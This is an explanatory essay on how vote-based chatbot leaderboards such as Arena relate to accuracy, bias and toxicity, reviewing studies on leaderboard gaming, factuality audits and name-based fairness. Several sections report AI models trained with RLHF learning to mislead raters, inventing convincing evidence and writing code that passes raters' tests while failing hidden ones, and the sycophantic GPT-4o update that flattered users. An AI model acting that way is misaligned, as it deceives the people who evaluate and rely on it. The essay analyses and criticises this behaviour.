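Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes their mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had a ground truth. Several people had settled the reading questions without a time limit, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per program.

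The researchers trained models with three rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

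They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in share of answers accepted | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
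|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but raters accepted more of their answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same questions. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

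Raters were no less careful with the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test a rater tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the earlier model's program.

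When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often.

The reading results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story down to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model being trained had little chance of finding the right answer. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they could not check the answer against it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training that used Arena votes, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

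They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance.

Wen and colleagues defended their choices in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated real raters, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. Their setup resembles a common situation in which a chatbot lacks the information to answer a question and the person asking can't check the reply. But it provides little evidence about questions that a model can answer correctly.

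The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human study for either task. A reading model that is right 72% of the time might still have become more persuasive when it is wrong.

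### Training for warmth

A developer can also train directly for a quality that people like. Cheerful answers tend to win on Arena, for example, and many companies want their chatbots to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training for warmth affects accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the replies in a warmer style meant to keep the content, and trained five models from 2024 on the results.

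The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When users stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

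To check whether any retraining would have caused the same problem, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. A developer who looked only at those tests could easily have missed the problem.

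The experiment used neither votes nor a reward model. The preprint version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) stressed that the models lost accuracy without any training on preferences. The researchers did not test whether raters would have voted for the warm models over the originals. It is also hard to change an answer's tone without changing its content a little. If the rewritten replies softened some corrections, the models may have learned to do the same. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect, so developers may be able to limit the loss of accuracy through the method they use to make a model warm.

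### Llama 4's two versions

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

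LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025). LMArena then tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

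Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation. LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "experimental" in the name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But Meta did not tell readers that the score came from a different model from the one they could download.

The gap between the two versions suggests that customisation can move a model far up the ranking. It does not show that the customised version was less accurate, because the votes don't measure whether its answers were true. Style probably explains part of its success, since its rank fell when Arena's researchers adjusted for tone and emoji.

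Arena has since closed this gap. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has re-evaluated it.

### Publishing the best of many scores

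Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested many versions on Arena without revealing whose they were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues counted 27 on the main site in March 2025 and another 16 on its ranking for models that interpret images. Google tested 10 on the main site between January and March. Companies did not have to publish all the results. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to voters less often than they expected.

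Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits several copies of one model whose true score is 1,400. Different people vote on each copy, so the measured scores scatter around 1,400 by chance. The table shows how far above 1,400 the highest score is on average, depending on the typical size of the chance error (its standard deviation).

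| Copies tested | Typical error of 5 points | Typical error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +3 | +6 |
| 10 | +8 | +15 |
| 27 | +10 | +20 |
| 50 | +11 | +22 |

If the typical error was 10 points, a company that tested 27 copies of a model and published only the best score would report about 1,420 instead of 1,400. A 20-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 53%, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

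Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from the noise.

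The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report two different results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the simulated scores. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This matches the table for a typical error of 5 points and is the more realistic estimate of what luck alone can add.

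Arena also pointed out that the inflation fades as new votes come in. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, another 3,000 votes cast after the selection would roughly halve the excess.

Voters may also have a real preference for one version of a model over another. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, although chance could explain part of that gap as well. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena argued that such differences are not a problem, because benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best model. The Decoder reported that Arena had publicly called it a good thing to help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences".

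This defence works if the ranking is only meant to show what people prefer. If it is read as a guide to accuracy, picking the version that wins the most votes still tunes the model to a proxy for accuracy, and new votes will not correct for errors that voters tend to miss.

Companies can use Arena data to train models as well as to choose between versions. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts resembling those on Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. The result is evidence that a model can adapt to Arena's kind of prompt, but weaker evidence that adapting makes it less accurate.

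Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither. It said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It did promise that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

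The current policy is broader. Arena labels any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. But companies may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the versions they don't want. Readers therefore can't tell from a score how many versions the company tested.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden attempts would make chance a plausible explanation for a model's lead. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many attempts were actually made. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies tend to succeed and fail on the same test questions, so one is less likely to come out ahead by luck. In their examples, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Similarity may reduce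 the correction less on Arena, where each version faces different prompts and voters.

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by tests with known answers. Of 394 leads by one company's model over the model ranked just below it, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden attempts. Private testing is therefore a secondary concern for most neighbouring places on that leaderboard, though it can affect whether one of the few clear leads is real. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many versions they tested and request a record showing that they chose those versions before seeing any results.

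### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the clearest case of user approval misleading a developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

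Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model because users had responded well.

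OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. If people like being agreed with, a model that has learned to agree with them will do well on both. The expert testers were more useful because they judged whether the model behaved as it should, rather than whether they enjoyed its answers.

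OpenAI's account is less informative about accuracy. The company did not publish error rates for the update, and the update's good results in mathematics and coding suggest that the model had not lost much ability. OpenAI also did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes. Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from users reacting to their own conversations, as in this case, from the judgments of hired raters. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they are closer to ChatGPT's users than to hired raters.

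After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also promised to hold back a model over problems such as deception or invented facts, even if users in a trial preferred it.

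## Do rankings built on votes still track accuracy?

Rankings built on votes usually place a much more accurate model above a less accurate one. They are far less reliable when two models are close in accuracy, as neighbours on a leaderboard often are.

A ranking can be more accurate than the votes behind it, because mistakes that affect all models alike mostly cancel out over thousands of votes. But mistakes that favour one model, such as voters preferring its long answers, still distort the ranking.

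### A worked example

Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, only A is right on 32 (0.8 × 0.4) and only B is right on 12 (0.2 × 0.6). Both are right on 48 and both are wrong on 8. On those 56 questions, voters have no reason based on accuracy to prefer either model.

Suppose too that voters choose the correct answer 65% of the time when only one is correct. A then wins about 21 of the 32 questions that only A got right and about 4 of the 12 that only B got right, or 25 in all. If voters choose at random on the other 56, A wins 28 of them and finishes with 53% of the votes.

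These voters rank the better model first, even though they choose the wrong answer more than a third of the time when only one is right. But their votes greatly understate its lead. A makes half as many mistakes as B, but its 53% win rate gives it a lead of only about 21 points on Arena's scale. Distinguishing that lead from an even split would take roughly 1,100 votes between the two models.

Model B can overtake model A without becoming more accurate. It already wins 19 of the 44 questions that only one model got right, so it needs to win 31 of the other 56, or about 55%. It could do that with a style that voters like more. In Arena's 2024 data, a typical difference in length gave the longer answer an advantage of about that size.

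If voters choose at random whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, the calculation reduces to a simple formula:

A's win rate = 50% + (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) × (how often voters choose the only correct answer − 50%)

In the example, that is 50% plus 0.20 × 0.15, or 53%. The table shows the same calculation for a wider and a narrower accuracy gap, still assuming that voters choose the correct answer 65% of the time when only one is correct.

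| A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's win rate if the other questions are coin flips | Share of the other questions B needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 59% | 76% |
| 80% | 60% | 53% | 55% |
| 82% | 80% | 50.3% | 50.4% |

With a wide gap, B would need an overwhelming advantage in style. With a gap of two percentage points, almost any advantage is enough.

Real voters may do better than 65%, at least in mathematics. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports an analysis of 2,773 mathematical prompts with definite answers, using two language models to mark the responses. Voters picked the correct answer as the winner 74% of the time. At that rate, A would win 55% of the votes in the example, and B would need to win 59% of the other questions to catch up.

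The example also rests on a generous assumption about voters, that style sways them only when both models are right or both are wrong. If B's style also swayed them on the 44 questions that only one model got right, B would overtake A sooner.

### Do voters agree with experts?

In a 2024 paper, LMSYS, the group that founded Arena, compared users' votes with experts' judgments. It took 160 contests in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, had faced either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, who were told to check the facts carefully, judged the answers again without knowing which model wrote them.

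| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with expert 1 | Voters agreed with expert 2 | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The founders took these figures as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. Voters agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other, and the founders attributed this gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

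Chance could explain much of the agreement between voters and experts, because one model was so much stronger. Voters favoured GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13b 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on about 75% of contests (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), more than the 72.8% on which the voters and the first expert agreed. For the other three comparisons between voters and experts, chance agreement would be 67% to 73%, and actual agreement was between 5 and 12 points higher.

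The calculation is rough because it ignores ties, but it suggests that most of the agreement came from both groups recognising that GPT-4-Turbo was generally better. The figures are much weaker evidence on whether voters and experts had the same opinion of a particular answer, and they don't show how well voters judge models that are nearly equal.

The voters' mistakes narrowed the winner's margin, as expected from the worked example, but did not change the winner. Experts picked GPT-4-Turbo in 87% to 89% of its contests with Llama-2-13b and 83% to 89% of those with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Voters picked it in 81% and 76%, respectively.

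*VisionArena* (2024) reports a later check on models that interpret images, which covered many more match-ups. Four doctoral students judged five match-ups for each pair of models. Individual voters agreed with these experts 72% of the time, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Agreement was closer for the models' scores, with a correlation of 0.88 between Bradley-Terry scores calculated from the experts' choices and those calculated from the public's votes.

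But these experts were stating their own preferences, so the result shows that a crowd can match experts' preferences, not their fact-checking. Miroyan and colleagues, whose experts agreed with 68% of Search Arena votes, likewise treat the winning answer as the one that suited the user better rather than the objectively correct one.

### Rankings by judges who looked for the correct answer

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether paired comparisons can recover a ranking by accuracy. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks, which are standard sets of such questions. They first ranked the models by how many questions they got right in each benchmark's usual format, including multiple choice. For the comparisons, they removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. They then showed pairs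 of these answers to a judge without the correct answer, and ranked the same models by Bradley-Terry scores based on the judge's choices.

The judges in this study were language models, not people. Remeli and Hardt asked them to pick the answer they were more confident was correct, rather than the one they preferred.

The table shows the results with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge. The last column gives the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Random ordering would give about 50%.

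| Benchmark | Subject | Models ranked | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic and professional fields | 12 | 6.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 20% |

On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

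SimpleQA is the benchmark closest to asking a chatbot for a fact, and the judge, gpt-oss-20b, did worst on it. It answered only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly itself, yet it put four-fifths of the pairs in the right order. OpenAI's o3, which answered 59.3% correctly, put only about 9% of pairs in the wrong order. But two other weak judges, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B, put about 42% and 38% in the wrong order, which is not much better than chance.

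Comparing answers still has an advantage over marking them one at a time. When gpt-oss-20b had to mark each SimpleQA answer as correct or incorrect, 38% of pairs ended up in the wrong order, versus 20% when it compared answers. A judge that doesn't know a fact may still recognize which of two answers is more plausible. Gemma 3, however, did better when it marked answers separately.

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. When Remeli and Hardt used only these comparisons to rank the models, 84% of model pairs were still in the right order. So even when correctness didn't separate the two answers, the judge tended to favour the more accurate model, whether for its style or for something else. In the worked example, by contrast, style distorts the ranking by moving B above A.

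One cue was what the researchers call echo, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer, repeating itself or inventing new questions. In an experiment with o3 as the judge, adding an echo to one of two answers that were both right or both wrong cut that answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was correct, adding an echo had no clear effect, because o3 could judge by correctness.

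Echo was a useful clue to accuracy because weaker models produced it more often. The researchers detected it in 98% of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, and in none from GPT-4o. It would help little in ranking today's leading chatbots, because they end their answers where they should.

Adjusting for length, formatting and an LLM judge's favouritism towards its own company's models made little difference to the rankings. Favouritism could matter more where answers have no ground truth. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

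Remeli and Hardt made the ranking task easier in two ways. They left out some models so that any two differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. This mattered little on GSM8K, where bringing the total to 41 models raised the share of pairs in the wrong order only to about 9%. On SimpleQA, they also left out comparisons in which a model had declined to answer, as Claude models did on 36% to 62% of the questions. People strongly dislike refusals, so a human voter would be most likely to prefer a wrong guess to an honest "I don't know" in these comparisons.

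The researchers caution that they did not test open-ended questions or models tuned to win comparisons.

### Arena's fact-checks

Arena has the votes and conversations needed to study open-ended questions. In *Factuality in the Arena* (July 2026), it acknowledged that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow. It also introduced an automated audit.

The audit starts with a random sample of contests. Software splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. For example, it keeps a claim about the US president's age but drops claims about whether the president is doing a good job or how old a boy in a made-up story is. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims it has already verified.

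The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. Suppose one answer makes five claims with an average probability of 0.95 and the other makes ten with an average of 0.85. The first wins, although the second probably contains more true statements (an expected 8.5, against 4.75).

If only one answer makes checkable claims, Arena counts the comparison as a tie when those claims are true on the whole, and as a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither answer makes any, Arena drops the comparison. An answer with no checkable claims therefore never loses on factuality.

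By July 2026 Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 ordinary text contests and 40,000 contests between models with web search. It judged 87% of the claims in the text contests to be true, and 89% of those in the search contests. The average text answer contained five claims. If each claim independently had an 87% chance of being true, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

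Arena found only a "weak positive correlation" between a model's factuality score and its preference score. Most of the models that voters liked best scored lower as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell heavily. Preference scores rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more factual.

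Rather than replace the votes, Arena combined them with the fact-checks. It looks for the set of Bradley-Terry scores that best predicts both kinds of result:

total error = 0.75 × error in predicting votes + 0.25 × error in predicting factuality results

A small extra term keeps the scores from becoming extreme. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but A's average result in the factuality comparisons is 30%. If these were the only two models, the combined scores would give A a 52.5% chance of winning (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%), and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 17. This method penalises false claims directly but, unlike style control, does not try to remove the influence of presentation.

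*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (Arena, 2026) gives two reasons for not relying on factuality alone. The checks are "very pedantic", and the easiest way for a model to avoid false claims is to make none. The combined ranking is an optional setting, and Arena had announced no change to that by late October 2026. Most visitors therefore still see a ranking that doesn't directly account for whether answers are true.

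The audit relies on AI systems to decide what is true, and Arena's announcement gives no error rate for them. Averaging also treats all claims as equally important, so an answer with nine correct statements about a medicine's history and one wrong dose would still score about 90%.

### Why the findings differ

Remeli and Hardt found that comparisons closely track accuracy, while Arena found that votes barely track factuality. Both can be right, partly because they compared different ranges of models. The models Remeli and Hardt compared ranged from about 4% to 54% correct on SimpleQA. Models near the top of a leaderboard are much closer in accuracy. When accuracy varies little, differences in style and usefulness have more influence on the ranking.

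Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, found the same pattern in individual votes. They had a language model score both answers for accuracy, from 0 to 10, in 128,317 English-language Arena contests from 2024 and 2025. They estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and other features affected people's choices.

Accuracy affected votes more than anything else measured, but mainly when one answer was bad. If two answers were otherwise alike, a typical voter would prefer one scored 7 for accuracy to one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but would prefer a perfect 10 to a 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 60% of the time, so extra length could outweigh the difference between a 7 and a 10.

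Accuracy had even less influence on prompts where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. On those prompts, a perfectly accurate answer's win rate against one rated 7 for accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. The researchers also estimated that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, but that figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly preferred inaccurate answers.

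These accuracy scores also come from a language model, which received only the prompt and the answer and could have scored a plausible but wrong answer as correct. When a second model rescored a sample, the two models' scores fell in the same range (low, middle or high) about 81% of the time. They often differed for answers in the middle range.

Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores. The rest was variation among answers from the same model, which may answer one question very well and get the next one wrong. Therefore, even if voters often reward accuracy, the resulting ranking may not separate the leading models by how accurate they are.

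The judges' instructions also matter. Remeli and Hardt told their judges to look for the correct answer, whereas Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs. Giving Arena's voters the same instruction might not close the gap. Wu and Aji asked both crowdworkers and GPT-4 to judge accuracy separately, which helped GPT-4 much more. A language model's success at choosing the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that volunteers would choose it too.

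Exam questions also differ from the things people ask a chatbot. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared human votes with benchmark results for ten chatbots, each trained by a different AI agent from the same base model. People voted in a blind arena, at a conference and online. The chatbots' ratings, based on 795 votes, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their overall progress on 12 benchmarks.

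The French votes analysed by Zilinskas and colleagues had a similar correlation, 0.717, with a broad index of ability. Both correlations are well below Remeli and Hardt's 0.9, but they are much too high for votes to be unrelated to ability.

In RSI Arena, the correlation was 0.77 for GPQA Diamond's science questions, but 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions. The chatbot with the best score in one of those competitions came eighth of ten in the votes. It reasoned at great length before answering, which helps with hard mathematics, but in 8.6% of its arena answers the reasoning used up the length limit and the software had to prompt it for a final answer. Only 12% of the questions in the arena were about mathematics. People also wanted analysis, explanations, facts and advice.

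A high correlation also doesn't prove that voters were responding to accuracy. The typical length of a chatbot's answers correlated with its rating at 0.78, slightly more strongly than the benchmarks did. If better-trained chatbots also write longer answers, people who vote for the longer answer will produce a ranking that looks fairly accurate.

That kind of agreement may not last once developers start pursuing votes. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. In a new round of voting, the correlation between ratings and benchmark progress fell from 0.73 to 0.19. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even after adjustment for style, it gained 172 points relative to an unchanged reference model, while its benchmark results barely moved. With only ten chatbots, the correlations are imprecise, and anything below about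 0.65 could be due to chance. One of the chatbots also lost benchmark points largely because it stopped giving its answers in the required format.

"Accuracy" meant different things in these studies. A benchmark scores only the final answer, so a model gets no credit for nine true statements followed by a wrong conclusion. Arena's audit would give that answer a high score, and would give full marks to an answer that was true but didn't solve the problem. Voters may be right to reject such an answer. The correlation between votes and factuality is therefore weak partly because voters care whether an answer does what they asked, which is part of what many people mean by a correct answer.

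### Voters' rising standards

Rankings from different years are also hard to compare because the voters change as well as the models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Within the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, increasing in every pair.

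Changes to the website did not explain the rise, and neither did harder prompts, as far as the researchers could measure difficulty. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better chatbots and expected more. They may also have learned to notice more flaws, but the data can't separate that effect from higher expectations.

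Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend up or down. "Stronger" here means scoring higher in the votes, not being more accurate. The steady rate is reassuring about the order of the models, but it gives no sign that pickier voters had become better at telling strong answers from weak ones.

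The share of "both are bad" votes is therefore a poor measure of progress. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of all votes that rejected both answers rose slightly over that period, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Rising standards can also narrow the gaps between scores, because a "both are bad" vote counts as a tie. If the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties, an increase in "both are bad" votes from 15.5% to 23.3% shrinks its lead from about 77 points to about 68. This happens even though neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes.

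Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in an arena to measure this drift. When they estimated the drift from other models' contests and subtracted it, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their data end in August 2024 and don't show whether standards kept rising at the same rate after that.

Arena's own changes also make scores harder to compare over time. In May 2026, it began counting votes from contests inserted into one-model chats. Arena says these votes involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. Each is a vote for one answer over the other, so none can show that both were bad. A model's score may change from one year to the next because the prompts or voters are different, even if the model gives the same answers.

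## Why can votes miss bias and toxicity?

A careful rater can find a factual error in a single answer, but much social bias lies in the difference between a model's answers to different people, and each voter sees only the answers they get. Toxicity is usually visible when it occurs, but it can be so rare that even voters who always vote against it hardly change a model's score.

### Rare harms barely move a score

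Suppose two models are equally good, except that one of them writes something toxic in one answer out of every 1,000. Suppose too that voters reject every one of those toxic answers. The model still wins half of its other contests, so its overall win rate is 0.999 × 50%, or 49.95%. On Arena's scale it loses about a third of a point:

400 × log₁₀(0.4995 / 0.5005) ≈ −0.35

A model that is toxic in one answer out of 100 would lose about 3.5 points, and one that is toxic in one out of 10 would lose about 35. Longer answers could make up even the larger loss, since each standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 points in Arena's 2024 data.

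Distinguishing a win rate of 49.95% from an even split would take roughly 3.8 million votes on that one model. Arena lists a model after 1,000 votes, and there is a 37% chance that the model in the example will not have written any toxic answers by then. Counting toxic answers directly needs far less data, since a sample of 10,000 answers would contain about ten toxic ones.

The calculation assumes that voters penalize toxic answers, but those who ask for insults may reward them. A model also loses only one contest for urging someone to hurt themselves, the same as for writing a dull poem. In the regression by Hosking and colleagues, harmful content was too rare to have any measurable effect on quality ratings.

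### A gap that no single answer shows

Suppose a chatbot suggests lower-paid jobs to 15% of users with women's names and to 5% of users with men's names. A woman who reads that she might enjoy working as a receptionist has little reason to object, because the suggestion is reasonable and some men get it too. Even if she suspects that her name made a difference, her own conversation can't confirm it, because a chatbot that treated everyone as it treats men would still make such suggestions to 5% of women. The pattern appears only across many answers. If 200 women and 200 men asked for the same advice, about 30 women and 10 men would get a lower-paid suggestion.

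Preference votes can miss bias in how a model treats different people, because finding it requires comparing the same model's answers to those people. A voter only compares two models' answers to their own prompt. The models may not even have the voter's name, which could trigger such bias, unless the voter types it.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared answers to the same request from users with different names, a comparison that a vote leaves out. They were studying fairness towards the user, which they call first-person fairness, rather than towards people the user asks about. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers collected 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to them, changing only the user's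 name.

Social scientists have long used the same method. In a 2004 study that Eloundou and colleagues cite, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

Chatbots present an extra difficulty because they can answer the same message differently each time, even under the same name. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot chose between the two meanings at random, a quarter of the pairs would give the woman a teaching project and the man an engineering one. That would look like a stereotype, but another quarter would do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted one from the other:

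net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

In the ECE example the two shares cancel, and the net rate is zero.

GPT-4o judged the pairs. When the researchers specified which group had received each answer, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They then withheld that information and asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would have to go to the woman.

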